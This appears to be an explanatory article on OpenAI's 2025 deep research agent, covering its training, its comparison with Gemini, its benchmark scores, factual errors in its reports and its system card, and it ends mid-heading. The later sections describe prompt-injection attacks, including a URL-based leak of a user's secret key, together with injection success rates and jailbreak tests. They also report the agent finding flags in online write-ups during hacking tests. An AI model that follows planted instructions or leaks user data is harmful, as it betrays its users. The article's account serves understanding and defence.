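# OpenAI's deep research agent of February 2025 and its system card

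## How deep research works, and how it differs from Gemini Deep Research

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that answers a question by reading web pages for up to half an hour and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025. It is an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searches and page visits, to finish a task. It spends most of a run collecting material, whereas an ordinary chatbot of that time answered in seconds, mostly from what it had learned in training.

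Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. Before answering, o3 works through the problem in a long stretch of intermediate text called its chain of thought. Google had already released a product with the same name and nearly the same purpose, Gemini Deep Research, on 11 December 2024. The shared name led people to compare the two, and at least one comparison that circulated in the first weeks was wrong.

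At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro tier, which cost 200 US dollars a month, could use deep research, and only in a web browser. They could run up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), said that each run took 5 to 30 minutes and that the feature was very compute-intensive, with longer queries requiring more computation. Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area did not get access until 5 February. Subscribers to the Plus tier, which cost 20 dollars a month, got it on 25 February.

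Most of what is public about how the agent was built comes from that post and from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's published report on the safety tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. This one came out 23 days after the launch. It describes the training in only a few paragraphs, but they are still the best available description of how the agent came to behave as it does.

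### Training

OpenAI trained deep research by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the launch post, OpenAI used the same methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. o1 had shown its strength in mathematics, code and other technical problems, while deep research practised on problems that required a web browser and the programming language Python.

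OpenAI built new datasets of browsing tasks to train deep research. Some tasks had a single correct answer that a program could check. For example, a task might ask what year a certain bridge opened. Others were open-ended, such as writing a report on a market, and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Open-ended tasks are harder to use in reinforcement learning because they have no answer key and human grading would be far too slow. OpenAI had another reasoning model grade the responses, using its own chain of thought to compare each one with the correct answer or the rubric.

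In each round of training, roughly, the model received a task and its tools, searched, opened pages, perhaps ran some code, and wrote a response. The grader scored the response, and the score was used to update the model. OpenAI called the process "end-to-end", which in machine learning usually means that the result of the whole attempt trains every decision that led to it. Engineers do not build separate components to write search queries, pick pages and summarise them. If a strange early search led to a good report, training reinforces that search too.

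Through this training, the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files, and to use Python for calculations, data analysis and graphs. It learned to plan a sequence of steps, backtrack when a line of search failed, change course in response to what it had just read, combine information from many websites into one piece of writing, and cite specific sentences or passages from its sources. OpenAI also reused the safety datasets from o1's training and added some new ones for browsing.

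Neither document gives the number of tasks, the share that were open-ended, an example of a rubric or the identity of the people who wrote the rubrics. The most important omission for anyone relying on deep research's reports is whether the grader ever opened the cited pages. A grader that has only a rubric can reward a report for covering the right topics and miss a wrong figure in it. Neither document shows that this happened, but the published description gives no reason to assume that training rewarded the accuracy of every sentence.

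### One run, from prompt to report

The user selects "deep research" in the ChatGPT message box and types a request, attaching files or spreadsheets if they help. ChatGPT then usually asks clarifying questions. Casey Newton tried the agent the day after its launch and described the experience in *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. He asked for a report on how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites that exchange posts through shared protocols. ChatGPT replied with four questions, including whether he had a traditional or an online-only publisher in mind, and how much technical detail he wanted on the two main protocols.

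Once the user has answered, the agent works alone. It searches, opens results, reads text, images and PDFs, and decides what to look for next based on what it has found. This research takes up most of the 5 to 30 minutes. At launch, the agent could access the open web and files the user had uploaded, but not paywalled material. On OpenAI's internal set of expert-level tasks, it succeeded more often when allowed more tool calls, such as searches or code runs. This partly explains why OpenAI chose to sell a slow product.

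When a question needs arithmetic, the agent writes and runs Python code. The system card gives two examples, Sweden's share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics and the average rainfall across California, Washington and Oregon in July 2023. In both cases, the agent finds the raw numbers on the web and uses code to calculate the answer. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's general-purpose model at the time, ran its code in the same sandbox.

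OpenAI also does not let deep research construct an arbitrary web address and visit it. This limits the harm from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads. Suppose a programmer pastes in code that contains a secret access key, and the agent then opens a page where the attacker has planted an instruction to visit the attacker's site with the key added to the end of the address. The visit alone would reveal the key, because the attacker's server records every address requested from it. The restriction blocks this leak even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

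While the agent works, a sidebar shows the steps it has taken and the sources it has used. According to the system card, deep research in ChatGPT uses a separate model, o3-mini with a custom prompt, to summarise the chain of thought. The sidebar text was therefore most likely a summary of o3's reasoning, and Newton's description of it as exposing some of the agent's chain of thought was probably not quite right. The summary is more useful for following the agent's progress than for learning why it relied on one page over another.

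When the research is finished, the user gets a notification and the report appears in the chat with citations. Reports were text only in the first weeks, and OpenAI promised to add embedded images and charts later.

### Gemini Deep Research at its launch

Google released its agent seven and a half weeks before OpenAI did. Dave Citron, a director of product management at Google, announced it in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (2024). The agent was available in English on the web to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of Google's assistant. Users picked "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research" from the list of models and typed a question.

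Gemini then drew up a multi-step research plan, which the user could revise or approve before browsing began. This step was the visible difference from OpenAI's agent. Gemini browsed for a few minutes and produced a report with links to its sources. The user could export the report to a Google Doc or refine it with follow-up questions.

Google later described the engineering more fully on its product page, *Gemini Deep Research*. The system splits the question into sub-tasks and works out which can run at the same time and which must wait for others. At each step the model reasons over what it has gathered, looks for gaps and discrepancies, and chooses what to do next. When it has enough information, it writes the report and reviews the draft several times. The planner and the models that carry out the sub-tasks share a record of progress, so one failed call does not force the whole job to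 start again. To keep hundreds of pages available to the model, Google relied on Gemini's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which holds one million tokens, or word fragments, and added a retrieval system that looks up earlier material. Google has revised the page since 2024, so some of these features may have been added after the launch.

In Google's launch post, Citron wrote that Gemini browses by "searching, finding interesting pieces of information and then starting a new search", and that it repeats this process multiple times. Android Authority's *Gemini's latest tool promises to turn hours of research into mere minutes* (2024) described the same loop on launch day, though its reporter was relaying Google's post and not testing the product. A common early description of the two products said that OpenAI's agent looked for more sources as needed, while Google's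 gathered them all before writing. The launch post contradicts the part about Google. Users may have got that impression because they approve a plan before watching the agent carry it out.

This doesn't show that the two agents were equally flexible. Citron's post is a company's description of its own design, and a loop that permits new searches may still make poor use of them. Google published nothing that would establish how often Gemini 1.5 Pro changed direction in the middle of a run.

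### Documented differences and inferred ones

The companies' own documents and Newton's column support the following comparison of the two products as they stood at launch.

| | deep research | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | early version of o3, a reasoning model | Gemini 1.5 Pro, a standard language model |
| Price of access | 200 dollars a month | about a tenth of that |
| Before the run | clarifying questions | a research plan to edit or approve |
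| Length of a run | 5 to 30 minutes | a few minutes |
| Training for the task | end-to-end reinforcement learning on browsing tasks | training in planning, research and synthesis, by a method Google did not name |

The last row compares what the two companies documented about training. OpenAI documented end-to-end training, and Google did not. Google states that it trained Gemini models for this work, including for long multi-step planning, so it would be wrong to say that only OpenAI trained its agent. Google's account of the first version doesn't mention reinforcement learning over whole browsing sessions, though Google may or may not have done something of the kind.

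Google describes an architecture in which a planner hands out sub-tasks, some of them in parallel. OpenAI describes one model that learned to plan and carry out a single sequence of steps on the web. Google probably does put more of the structure into software around the model, while OpenAI leaves more of it to the model. But OpenAI wrote very little about the software around deep research, so this contrast is partly inferred from what it didn't describe.

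Newton gave both agents the same Fediverse question, putting it to Gemini Deep Research a few days before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's agent took five minutes to produce a 4,955-word report. It covered ways for publishers to make money and the trade-offs of each, gave real examples of news sites that were joining the network, and compared the two main protocols. Google's report was around 2,000 words. Newton found that it covered many of the same basic ideas more abstractly, without the detailed trade-offs, and called it "shallower in every way", though moderately useful on its own.

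Newton attributed the gap to OpenAI's agent using a reasoning model while Gemini Deep Research used a standard one. That is plausible, and Google reported a dramatic improvement in quality when it later moved Gemini Deep Research to a reasoning model. However, the test can't establish that the models caused the gap, because the products also differed in their training and in how much computation their makers could afford at the price. OpenAI's agent also had the answers to four clarifying questions, so the inputs differed even though the query was the same. The test also covered only one question, and its one reader already knew the subject.

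Newton also asked deep research to explain how it worked and compare itself with Google's product, with worse results. The report wrongly placed Google's release soon after OpenAI's. The story was less than a day old and much of the coverage was behind paywalls, which made the task hard for an agent that depends on what it can find. However, Google's launch post had been on the open web since December.

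### Later versions

OpenAI changed the product several times over the next year and a half. On 24 April 2025 it added a lighter version that ran on o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, and raised the monthly limits to 250 queries for Pro, 25 for Plus and 5 for free users. Anyone who used up the full version's allowance switched automatically to the lighter one. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with a visual browser, and kept the original as a separate menu option. The largest revision, on 10 February 2026, let users connect deep research to other apps, confine its searches to sites they trusted, and interrupt a run to redirect it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported that the same update moved the feature from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, deep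 research also came to ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for office tasks and programming, where it can deliver its findings as a presentation or a spreadsheet.

As far as the public record shows, the o3 version described above is no longer available, so early tests of deep research can't be repeated on the same system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced on 19 March 2026 that the "legacy deep research mode" would be removed a week later. The entry names no model, but the legacy mode was presumably the one from before February, which ran on o3 and o4-mini. Outside developers reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 for both o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. OpenAI has also scheduled the general-purpose o3 model to leave the API on 11 December 2026.

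The model that replaced o3 is harder to identify. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, attributes the feature to "the latest models" without naming any. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 models in October, so one of those is probably the default. Users can also pick an older model for a task, but the page doesn't list the options, so there is a small chance that some form of o3 is still available.

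Google has also changed the model that Gemini Deep Research uses. It moved from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the reasoning model behind the improvement that Google reported, and then to Gemini 3, which the product page still named at the end of November 2026. In April 2026, Google released two stronger agents for developers, one of them called Deep Research Max. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that both run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Deep Research Max* says that the developer version uses the same research infrastructure as the consumer app, but the two may not use the same model. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, reached paying users of the app on 13 October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). It is unclear whether Gemini Deep Research has switched to it.

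The two designs have since become more alike. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, which announced a later version of its agent, credits "multi-step reinforcement learning for search", a kind of training that only OpenAI had documented in early 2025. ChatGPT now drafts a research plan for each run that the user can review and change before browsing begins, as Gemini's users could from launch.

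## Performance claims and errors in the reports

When OpenAI launched deep research, it announced record scores on two public tests and promised reports "at the level of a research analyst". The scores were real advances, but the test conditions make the lead over other systems hard to judge. Both tests also require short answers, while the product writes long reports, which can go wrong in more ways.

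### Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI reported that the model behind deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The next best model in OpenAI's table, o3-mini at its high setting, scored 13.0%, followed by o1 with 9.1% and GPT-4o with 3.3%.

Deep research had a browser and Python for this test, and the table lists no other model as having either. The scores for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, cover only the text questions, because those models can't read images. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *We're in Deep Research* (2025), called the jump quite big but said the comparison wasn't "an especially fair fight". OpenAI's table has no score for the same model without its tools, so readers can't tell from it how much of the gain came from o3 and how much from looking things up.

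Mowshowitz also quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, as saying that the exam's makers deliberately chose questions that the best models of the time got wrong. This lowers those models' scores, so anything released later looks better than it should. o3-mini also came out after the exam, so its 13.0% is a fairer comparison than GPT-4o's 3.3%.

Later models with tools have scored well above 26.6%, and by late 2026 the best answered most of the exam's questions correctly.

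### GAIA

GAIA is closer to the work that deep research does. Its questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short answer. An easy one asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website.

OpenAI reported a pass@1 of 67.36%, the average share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts at each question raised the score to 72.57%, with the largest gain on the hardest questions. The previous best was 63.64%. The single-attempt figure describes the product better because a ChatGPT user gets one run per query.

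That figure is 3.7 points above the old record, a lead of about six questions on the 165-question GAIA validation set that OpenAI used. Such a small gap can establish little. In the 2026 paper *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a business agent called LENI scored 75.2% on the same set, almost eight points above deep research, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

The answers to the validation set are also public. OpenAI found them "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites before running the test, but blocking can't remove answers that a model memorised in training. *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, from the company whose h2oGPTe agent held the previous record, reports that the agent's underlying models had memorised parts of the validation set and made suspiciously good guesses about how to search, even with the leaking sites blocked. H2O.ai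 had a reason to stress this, because it was promoting its own result on GAIA's separate test set, whose answers are private. However, GAIA's maintainers have since closed the validation leaderboard as "no longer informative".

LENI's developers tried to measure how much leaked answers had raised their own agent's score. They searched the records of its runs for the web addresses of known leaks and counted every flagged correct answer as a failure. The score fell from 75.2% to 70.9%, a difference of seven questions. OpenAI published no similar check for deep research, and a drop of that size would erase its lead.

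Another GAIA entry, from the company Trase, scored 70.3% on the validation set, which would beat deep research's single-attempt score. It is unclear whether Trase's score came before OpenAI's. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on a different agent, lists Trase's score without a date. Trase's backer, Red Cell Partners, announced the score in *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, an undated page that mentions OpenAI's February result and so was written after the launch. Neither source gives a reason to reject OpenAI's claim to the record. By June 2026, the top score on the private test set was 93.36%.

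On OpenAI's internal expert-level tasks, specialists judged that deep research had automated hours of difficult investigation. Its success rate correlated more strongly with a task's estimated economic value than with the hours a person would need. Outsiders can't repeat this test, because OpenAI kept the tasks private.

### OpenAI's own evidence on errors

The launch post acknowledged that deep research sometimes presented false statements as fact (hallucinated), though notably less often than existing ChatGPT models in OpenAI's internal tests. It could also struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours. Its confidence was poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not reliably match how often the model was right, and it often failed to convey uncertainty. These limitations are in tension with the same post's description of the output as a "well-documented, verified answer".

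OpenAI's system card put numbers on some of this. PersonQA, a test of facts about people in 18 categories, gave the following results.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% |
| deep research | 86% | 13% |

OpenAI thinks the 13% hallucination rate is an overestimate because some answers in its key were out of date. For instance, deep research might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. OpenAI did not publish a corrected rate. It also didn't say whether the older models could search the web. If they couldn't, much of the improvement in accuracy probably came from search.

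Deep research's accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 99%, so it seems to have given a definite answer almost every time. For o3-mini they add up to 37%, presumably because it often declined to answer. Deep research hallucinated only slightly less often than o3-mini but answered far more questions correctly.

Deep research showed the same readiness to answer on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a passage might mention an older and a younger colleague, followed by a question about which of them couldn't use the new software. The correct answer is "Unknown". Deep research got 63% of these ambiguous questions right, compared with 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1. When the passage did contain the answer, deep research was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o.

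OpenAI's explanation is that deep research is much less likely to say it doesn't know. In more than a third of the ambiguous cases, it picked an answer that the passage could not support. o1-preview, an early version of o1, also scored 63%, so web search is probably not the cause. The card gives the share of these guesses that avoided the stereotype as 66% in the text but 34% in the table.

One outside test seems to contradict the complaint about calibration. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 questions in Chinese for *BrowseComp-ZH*, each time working backwards from a short fact, such as a name or date, to a set of clues. They rejected any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google. Deep research answered 42.9% correctly, the highest score of any system they tested. The next best search product, ByteDance's Doubao, got 26.0%.

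Each system also had to state its confidence as a percentage. Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into five bands by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers, to get a calibration error. A system that stated 90% confidence every time and was right half the time would have an error of 40%. Deep research had an error of 9%, while the other search products had errors between 37% and 66%.

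This result is striking because OpenAI had called the product's calibration weak. But the test required only a short answer and a confidence score for each question, while a report contains dozens of statements, usually without confidence scores. The model may have estimated its uncertainty fairly well and still written everything in the same assured tone. That would fit OpenAI's complaint that the model failed to *convey* uncertainty, though a single test of 289 questions can't confirm this explanation.

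### Errors that readers found

OpenAI's product page included a sample report on smartphones, with a table of adoption by country. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked the table's split for Japan's smartphone market, 69% iOS and 31% Android, for which it cited Statista and Statcounter.

Neither source supported those numbers. Statcounter had not shown 69% for at least a year, and Evans considered it a poor source anyway. It measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners use their phones more. Statista republishes other organisations' data, and its figure came from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which reported 36% iOS and 63% Android, nearly the reverse of what the deep research report stated. Evans distrusted Kantar's data too, since it moved by up to 20 percentage points from month to month. A Japanese regulator's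 survey of phones in use found about 47% iOS and 53% Android.

The sample is tiny, but OpenAI had chosen the report to advertise the product. Evans concludes from it that a table saves him no time if he has to check every number. He says it wouldn't help if the next version got 91% of the table right instead of 85%, because he still couldn't trust it.

His example supports the point about time. To check the figure for Japan, he had to trace it from Statista back to Kantar and then find the regulator's survey, which is roughly what he would have done to compile the number himself. His claim that the number of mistakes doesn't matter is harder to accept, because he concedes that an expert who needs a 20-page report on a familiar subject could turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours and fix all the mistakes. That expert saves time because many errors stand out without a search, and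 fewer errors would mean less to fix. Evans's argument holds better for readers who need exact figures and can't spot the errors themselves.

Early reactions from specialists fit this distinction. In Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, an antitrust lawyer said, "I would use this model professionally." Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, found that the agent did one to two hours of initial desk research in about ten minutes, but thought it would not replace even a research assistant. Another user tried it on a complex subfield he knew well and found that about 90% of the result was a coherent summary and the rest was nonsense that a non-expert could not have spotted. These anecdotes come from people who chose their own questions and do not provide a general error rate.

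Subject knowledge also helps with omissions, which are harder to catch than false statements. The programmer Simon Willison called deep research the best tool of its kind he had tried, and thought a reader could catch most hallucinations by checking the references. But if a crucial fact never turned up in the agent's searches, the report won't mention it, and the reader will have no citation to check. Willison added that headings, citations and confident arguments can make a report look like the work of a PhD-level researcher.

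FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) describes six queries to which the company already knew the answers. One asked for a table of products from the security company Check Point and the types of attack they relate to. Deep research listed 34 of the 45 products, with no indication in the table that 11 were missing. Of the table's 170 cells, 118 were correct.

The other five failures were as follows:

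- Asked for the best reported score on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, it answered 17.5%. The correct figure was 34.5%, and it had missed the result for o1.
- It understated the UK's excess deaths during the pandemic, extrapolating from old data and looking for support on Reddit.
- It credited Statista with a well-known projection of the cost of cybercrime, although it had found the original document from Cybersecurity Ventures.
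- It took the size of the market for meat alternatives from a weak source, after reporting that it had read the authoritative one.
- Asked about OpenAI's current projects, it mixed confirmed work with speculation and left out several announced projects.

In the cybercrime and meat cases, the agent had already found the right document, so better searching alone would not have fixed the errors. FutureSearch develops AI research tools itself and had an interest in finding faults. It also chose the queries, so the six failures can't be used to estimate how often deep research failed in ordinary use.

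### Later comparisons with Google

Two studies from 2026 measured errors on a larger scale and included Google's agent. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of nine systems, and collected the reports from deep research and Gemini Deep Research in August and September 2025. An automated fact-checker running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini picked out checkable statements, with or without citations, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. The averages per report were as follows.

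| | deep research | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements checked | 46.0 | 87.0 |
| Right | 35.0 (76.2%) | 66.7 (76.6%) |
| Wrong | 2.7 (5.9%) | 4.2 (4.8%) |
| Unknown | 8.2 (17.9%) | 16.2 (18.6%) |

For most of the statements not marked right, the checker found too little evidence either way, so these results don't show a 24% error rate. The evidence contradicted about one statement in 17 from deep research and one in 21 from Gemini Deep Research. Google's agent still made more wrong statements per report, because its reports contained nearly twice as many claims.

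Four human experts labelled 80 of the statements, and the checker agreed with them 73% of the time when "wrong" and "unknown" counted as one category. Another expert, working with GPT-5.2, then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. Even so, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in the share of correct statements is too small to favour either product.

Google's Gemini Deep Research scored higher than OpenAI's deep research on the quality of its writing and analysis, with 8.51 out of 10 against 7.28. The scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the model behind Google's reports. To test for favouritism, Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-5. It gave every system a lower score but still ranked Gemini Deep Research first and deep research third, so favouritism probably doesn't explain Google's lead.

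The products differed much more in their citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that each agent cited in reports on 100 queries. When an address didn't work, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed. If they found none, they classed the address as hallucinated.

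By this measure, deep research invented 3.5% of the web addresses it cited, and Gemini Deep Research invented 13.3%. Google's agent also cited more pages per query, about 113 compared with 41, so its reports averaged roughly 15 invented addresses each, while OpenAI's averaged between one and two. Including pages that had gone offline, 10.1% of OpenAI's links and 18.5% of Google's were dead.

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" addresses may have belonged to real pages that it never saved. But its gaps would have to be very uneven to produce a difference this large. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict citations to pages the agent has visited, but they could not check this because they had no access to either system's internals.

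A working link may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Statista and Statcounter are real websites, so checking their addresses would not have revealed any problem with the Japanese smartphone figure. Rao and colleagues tested only whether the cited pages existed. Wang and colleagues' checker tested whether a statement was true, using any evidence it could find, so a correct statement with an irrelevant citation could pass.

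Both studies used the version of Gemini Deep Research that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results don't measure the accuracy of the original December 2024 product. Wang and colleagues collected their OpenAI reports after OpenAI had added the lighter o4-mini version of deep research, so some of those reports may have come from that model.

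## What the system card reported

The tests of false statements and bias described above fill only a few pages of the system card. Most of it is about whether deep research could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon.

### The ratings

OpenAI judged those dangers under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for catastrophic risks. The framework defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The version that applied to deep research, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), has four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low means the danger is not yet a significant problem, and Critical is the level of greatest concern.

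OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, and could further develop only those rated High or below. The line between Medium and High therefore mattered most for deep research. The framework defines that line as follows, in shortened form.

| | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | makes attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time a key task takes | develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help |
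| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | helps existing experts create a known threat | helps people with basic training create a known threat, or experts develop a new one |
| Persuasion | matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | matches a person who can change opinion across a country |
| Model autonomy | completes well-specified coding tasks, or chains of actions that gain it resources | does open-ended machine-learning research that brings self-improvement significantly closer |

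OpenAI tested two versions of deep research. It launched the post-mitigation model. Only researchers used the pre-mitigation model, which lacked the added safety training. Testing both matters because a model can refuse questions it is able to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20% in every category, while the launched model refused and scored zero.

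OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, rated deep research Medium in all four categories. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published two days before deep research launched, rated that model Low in that category. The committee uses test scores as indicators and then judges the risk level. OpenAI did not publish the scores that separate one level from the next, so outsiders can't check how close deep research came to High.

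OpenAI also warned that its results were lower bounds, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers had missed. Its confidence intervals may be too narrow. OpenAI calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem while keeping the set of problems fixed. If a model always solves five problems out of ten and always fails the other five, this method gives a score of 50% with no uncertainty, although ten different problems might have produced 30% or 70%.

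In April 2025, seven weeks after the card came out, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels from the rating scheme. It also allowed the release of a model rated High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old rule had barred the release of any model still rated High with its safeguards in place.

### Prompt injection and privacy

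An agent that reads web pages chosen by a search engine will sometimes read pages written by an attacker. OpenAI said prompt injection could make the agent give a wrong answer or leak private information the user had typed. It built a new test with five attacks designed to change the agent's final answer. The table shows how often they succeeded against the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models.

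| The attack tried to make the agent | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| answer "hacked" or similar | 4.04% | 0% | 9.38% | 0% |
| answer "access granted" or similar | 3.13% | 0% | 10.71% | 0% |
| give a random location | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
| advertise a website | 3.05% | 0% | 5.41% | 0% |
| do an irrelevant translation | 1.51% | 0% | 13.51% | 0% |

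Each text figure comes from about 200 cases, and the launched model failed only once in all 985 text cases. The image figures are much weaker evidence because each comes from only 27 to 39 cases. The 18.52% is five successful attacks in 27 attempts, and the 2.63% is one in 38. Even when no attack succeeded in 39 attempts, the true success rate could still be around 7%. But the pre-mitigation model seems to have been easier to fool with images than with text, since attacks succeeded in 11% of all image cases and 3% of text cases.

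None of the five attacks tried to extract private data, so the table covers only the first of the two harms OpenAI identified. To prevent leaks, OpenAI relied partly on the restriction on web addresses described earlier, but it did not report any measurement of how well the restriction worked.

OpenAI later published tests of data theft for ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. These figures exclude the product's other defences and come from a different model and browser, so they don't give a leak rate for deep research. But they suggest that near-perfect scores on the February test were weak evidence of resistance to data theft.

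OpenAI expected real attacks to be more advanced than its own test attacks. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* later confirmed a prompt injection flaw that could have exposed users' private data. The security firm Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. No attackers are known to have used it.

Browsing creates a privacy risk even without an attacker. A person's address, family ties and past activities may be on different websites, and an agent built to combine sources can put them into one profile. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

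OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for private information and added a blocklist. It then scored how well the agent followed its personal data policy, with 1.0 as a perfect score. On 55 prompts written by hand, a version without safeguards scored 0.69 and the launched agent scored 0.96. On 200 machine-written prompts, the scores were 0.78 and 0.98. If the scores are shares of prompts, the launched agent broke the policy about twice in the first set and four times in the second. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so it is unclear how many asked for a profile built from scattered facts, which is the risk that browsing adds, and how many just asked for a home address.

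Deep research gave a safe response to ordinary requests for forbidden content 97% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. On a harder set of requests, it did so 89% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On StrongReject, a test of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), its responses were safe 93% of the time, between GPT-4o at 89% and o1 at 99%.

### Hacking tests and contamination

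Browsing also made some of the tests less reliable. OpenAI measured hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. It used more than 100 challenges from public competitions, sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The model worked on a computer with common hacking tools installed.

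Because these competitions are public, people post solutions online. When OpenAI read the records of the agent's runs, it found many runs in which the agent had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in somebody's write-up. Such contamination, like GAIA's leaked answers, can raise a score without improving skill. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when the agent finds part of a solution without looking for one, or looks for a solution and finds a write-up of a different challenge. OpenAI does not count the second case as contamination.

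OpenAI published the following results for the launched model.

| | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 attempts, with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| 12 attempts, without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| One attempt, with browsing | 62.9% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| One attempt, with browsing, contaminated runs removed | 59.1% | 39% | 17.7% |

The headline figures of 91% and 70%, in the first row, use a measure called pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The bottom two rows use pass@1, as in the GAIA results. The two measures can give very different scores. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge would solve it at least once in 12 independent attempts about 72% of the time. The more generous measure makes some sense for hacking, since an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once.

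After OpenAI removed the affected runs, some challenges had fewer than 12 left, so it switched to single attempts for the contamination analysis. As a result, there are no versions of the 91% and 70% scores that exclude the affected runs. The closest substitutes are the results without browsing, where the collegiate score is 36 points lower.

After contaminated runs were removed, the single-attempt scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability, and that most of the apparent gain came from contamination. This is convincing, but the correction is rough because it removes more attempts at challenges with well-known solutions, so the remaining runs are a slightly different test. As with GAIA, the model may also have memorised some answers in training.

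The Medium rating doesn't depend on the contaminated runs. Deep research passed OpenAI's threshold for Medium without browsing, and it stayed below High even when OpenAI counted every contaminated success. Without browsing, it scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate challenges, although o1 took a slightly older version of the test that may have underestimated o1's ability.

OpenAI did not think releasing the model posed a significant risk to the public, because a capture-the-flag competition is much easier than a real attack. The player knows a weakness exists, gets a hint about the approach and doesn't have to avoid detection. A real intruder has to find several weaknesses, combine them and stay hidden for a long time. OpenAI promised to build a more realistic test, and the ChatGPT agent card reported on one in which the model had to break into two simulated networks from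 start to finish. No model broke into either network unaided or with hints, though several succeeded when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. For its capture-the-flag results, OpenAI now focused on runs without browsing, to exclude answers that a model had looked up.

The ratings rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model rated Critical, which can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

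### The biology forecast

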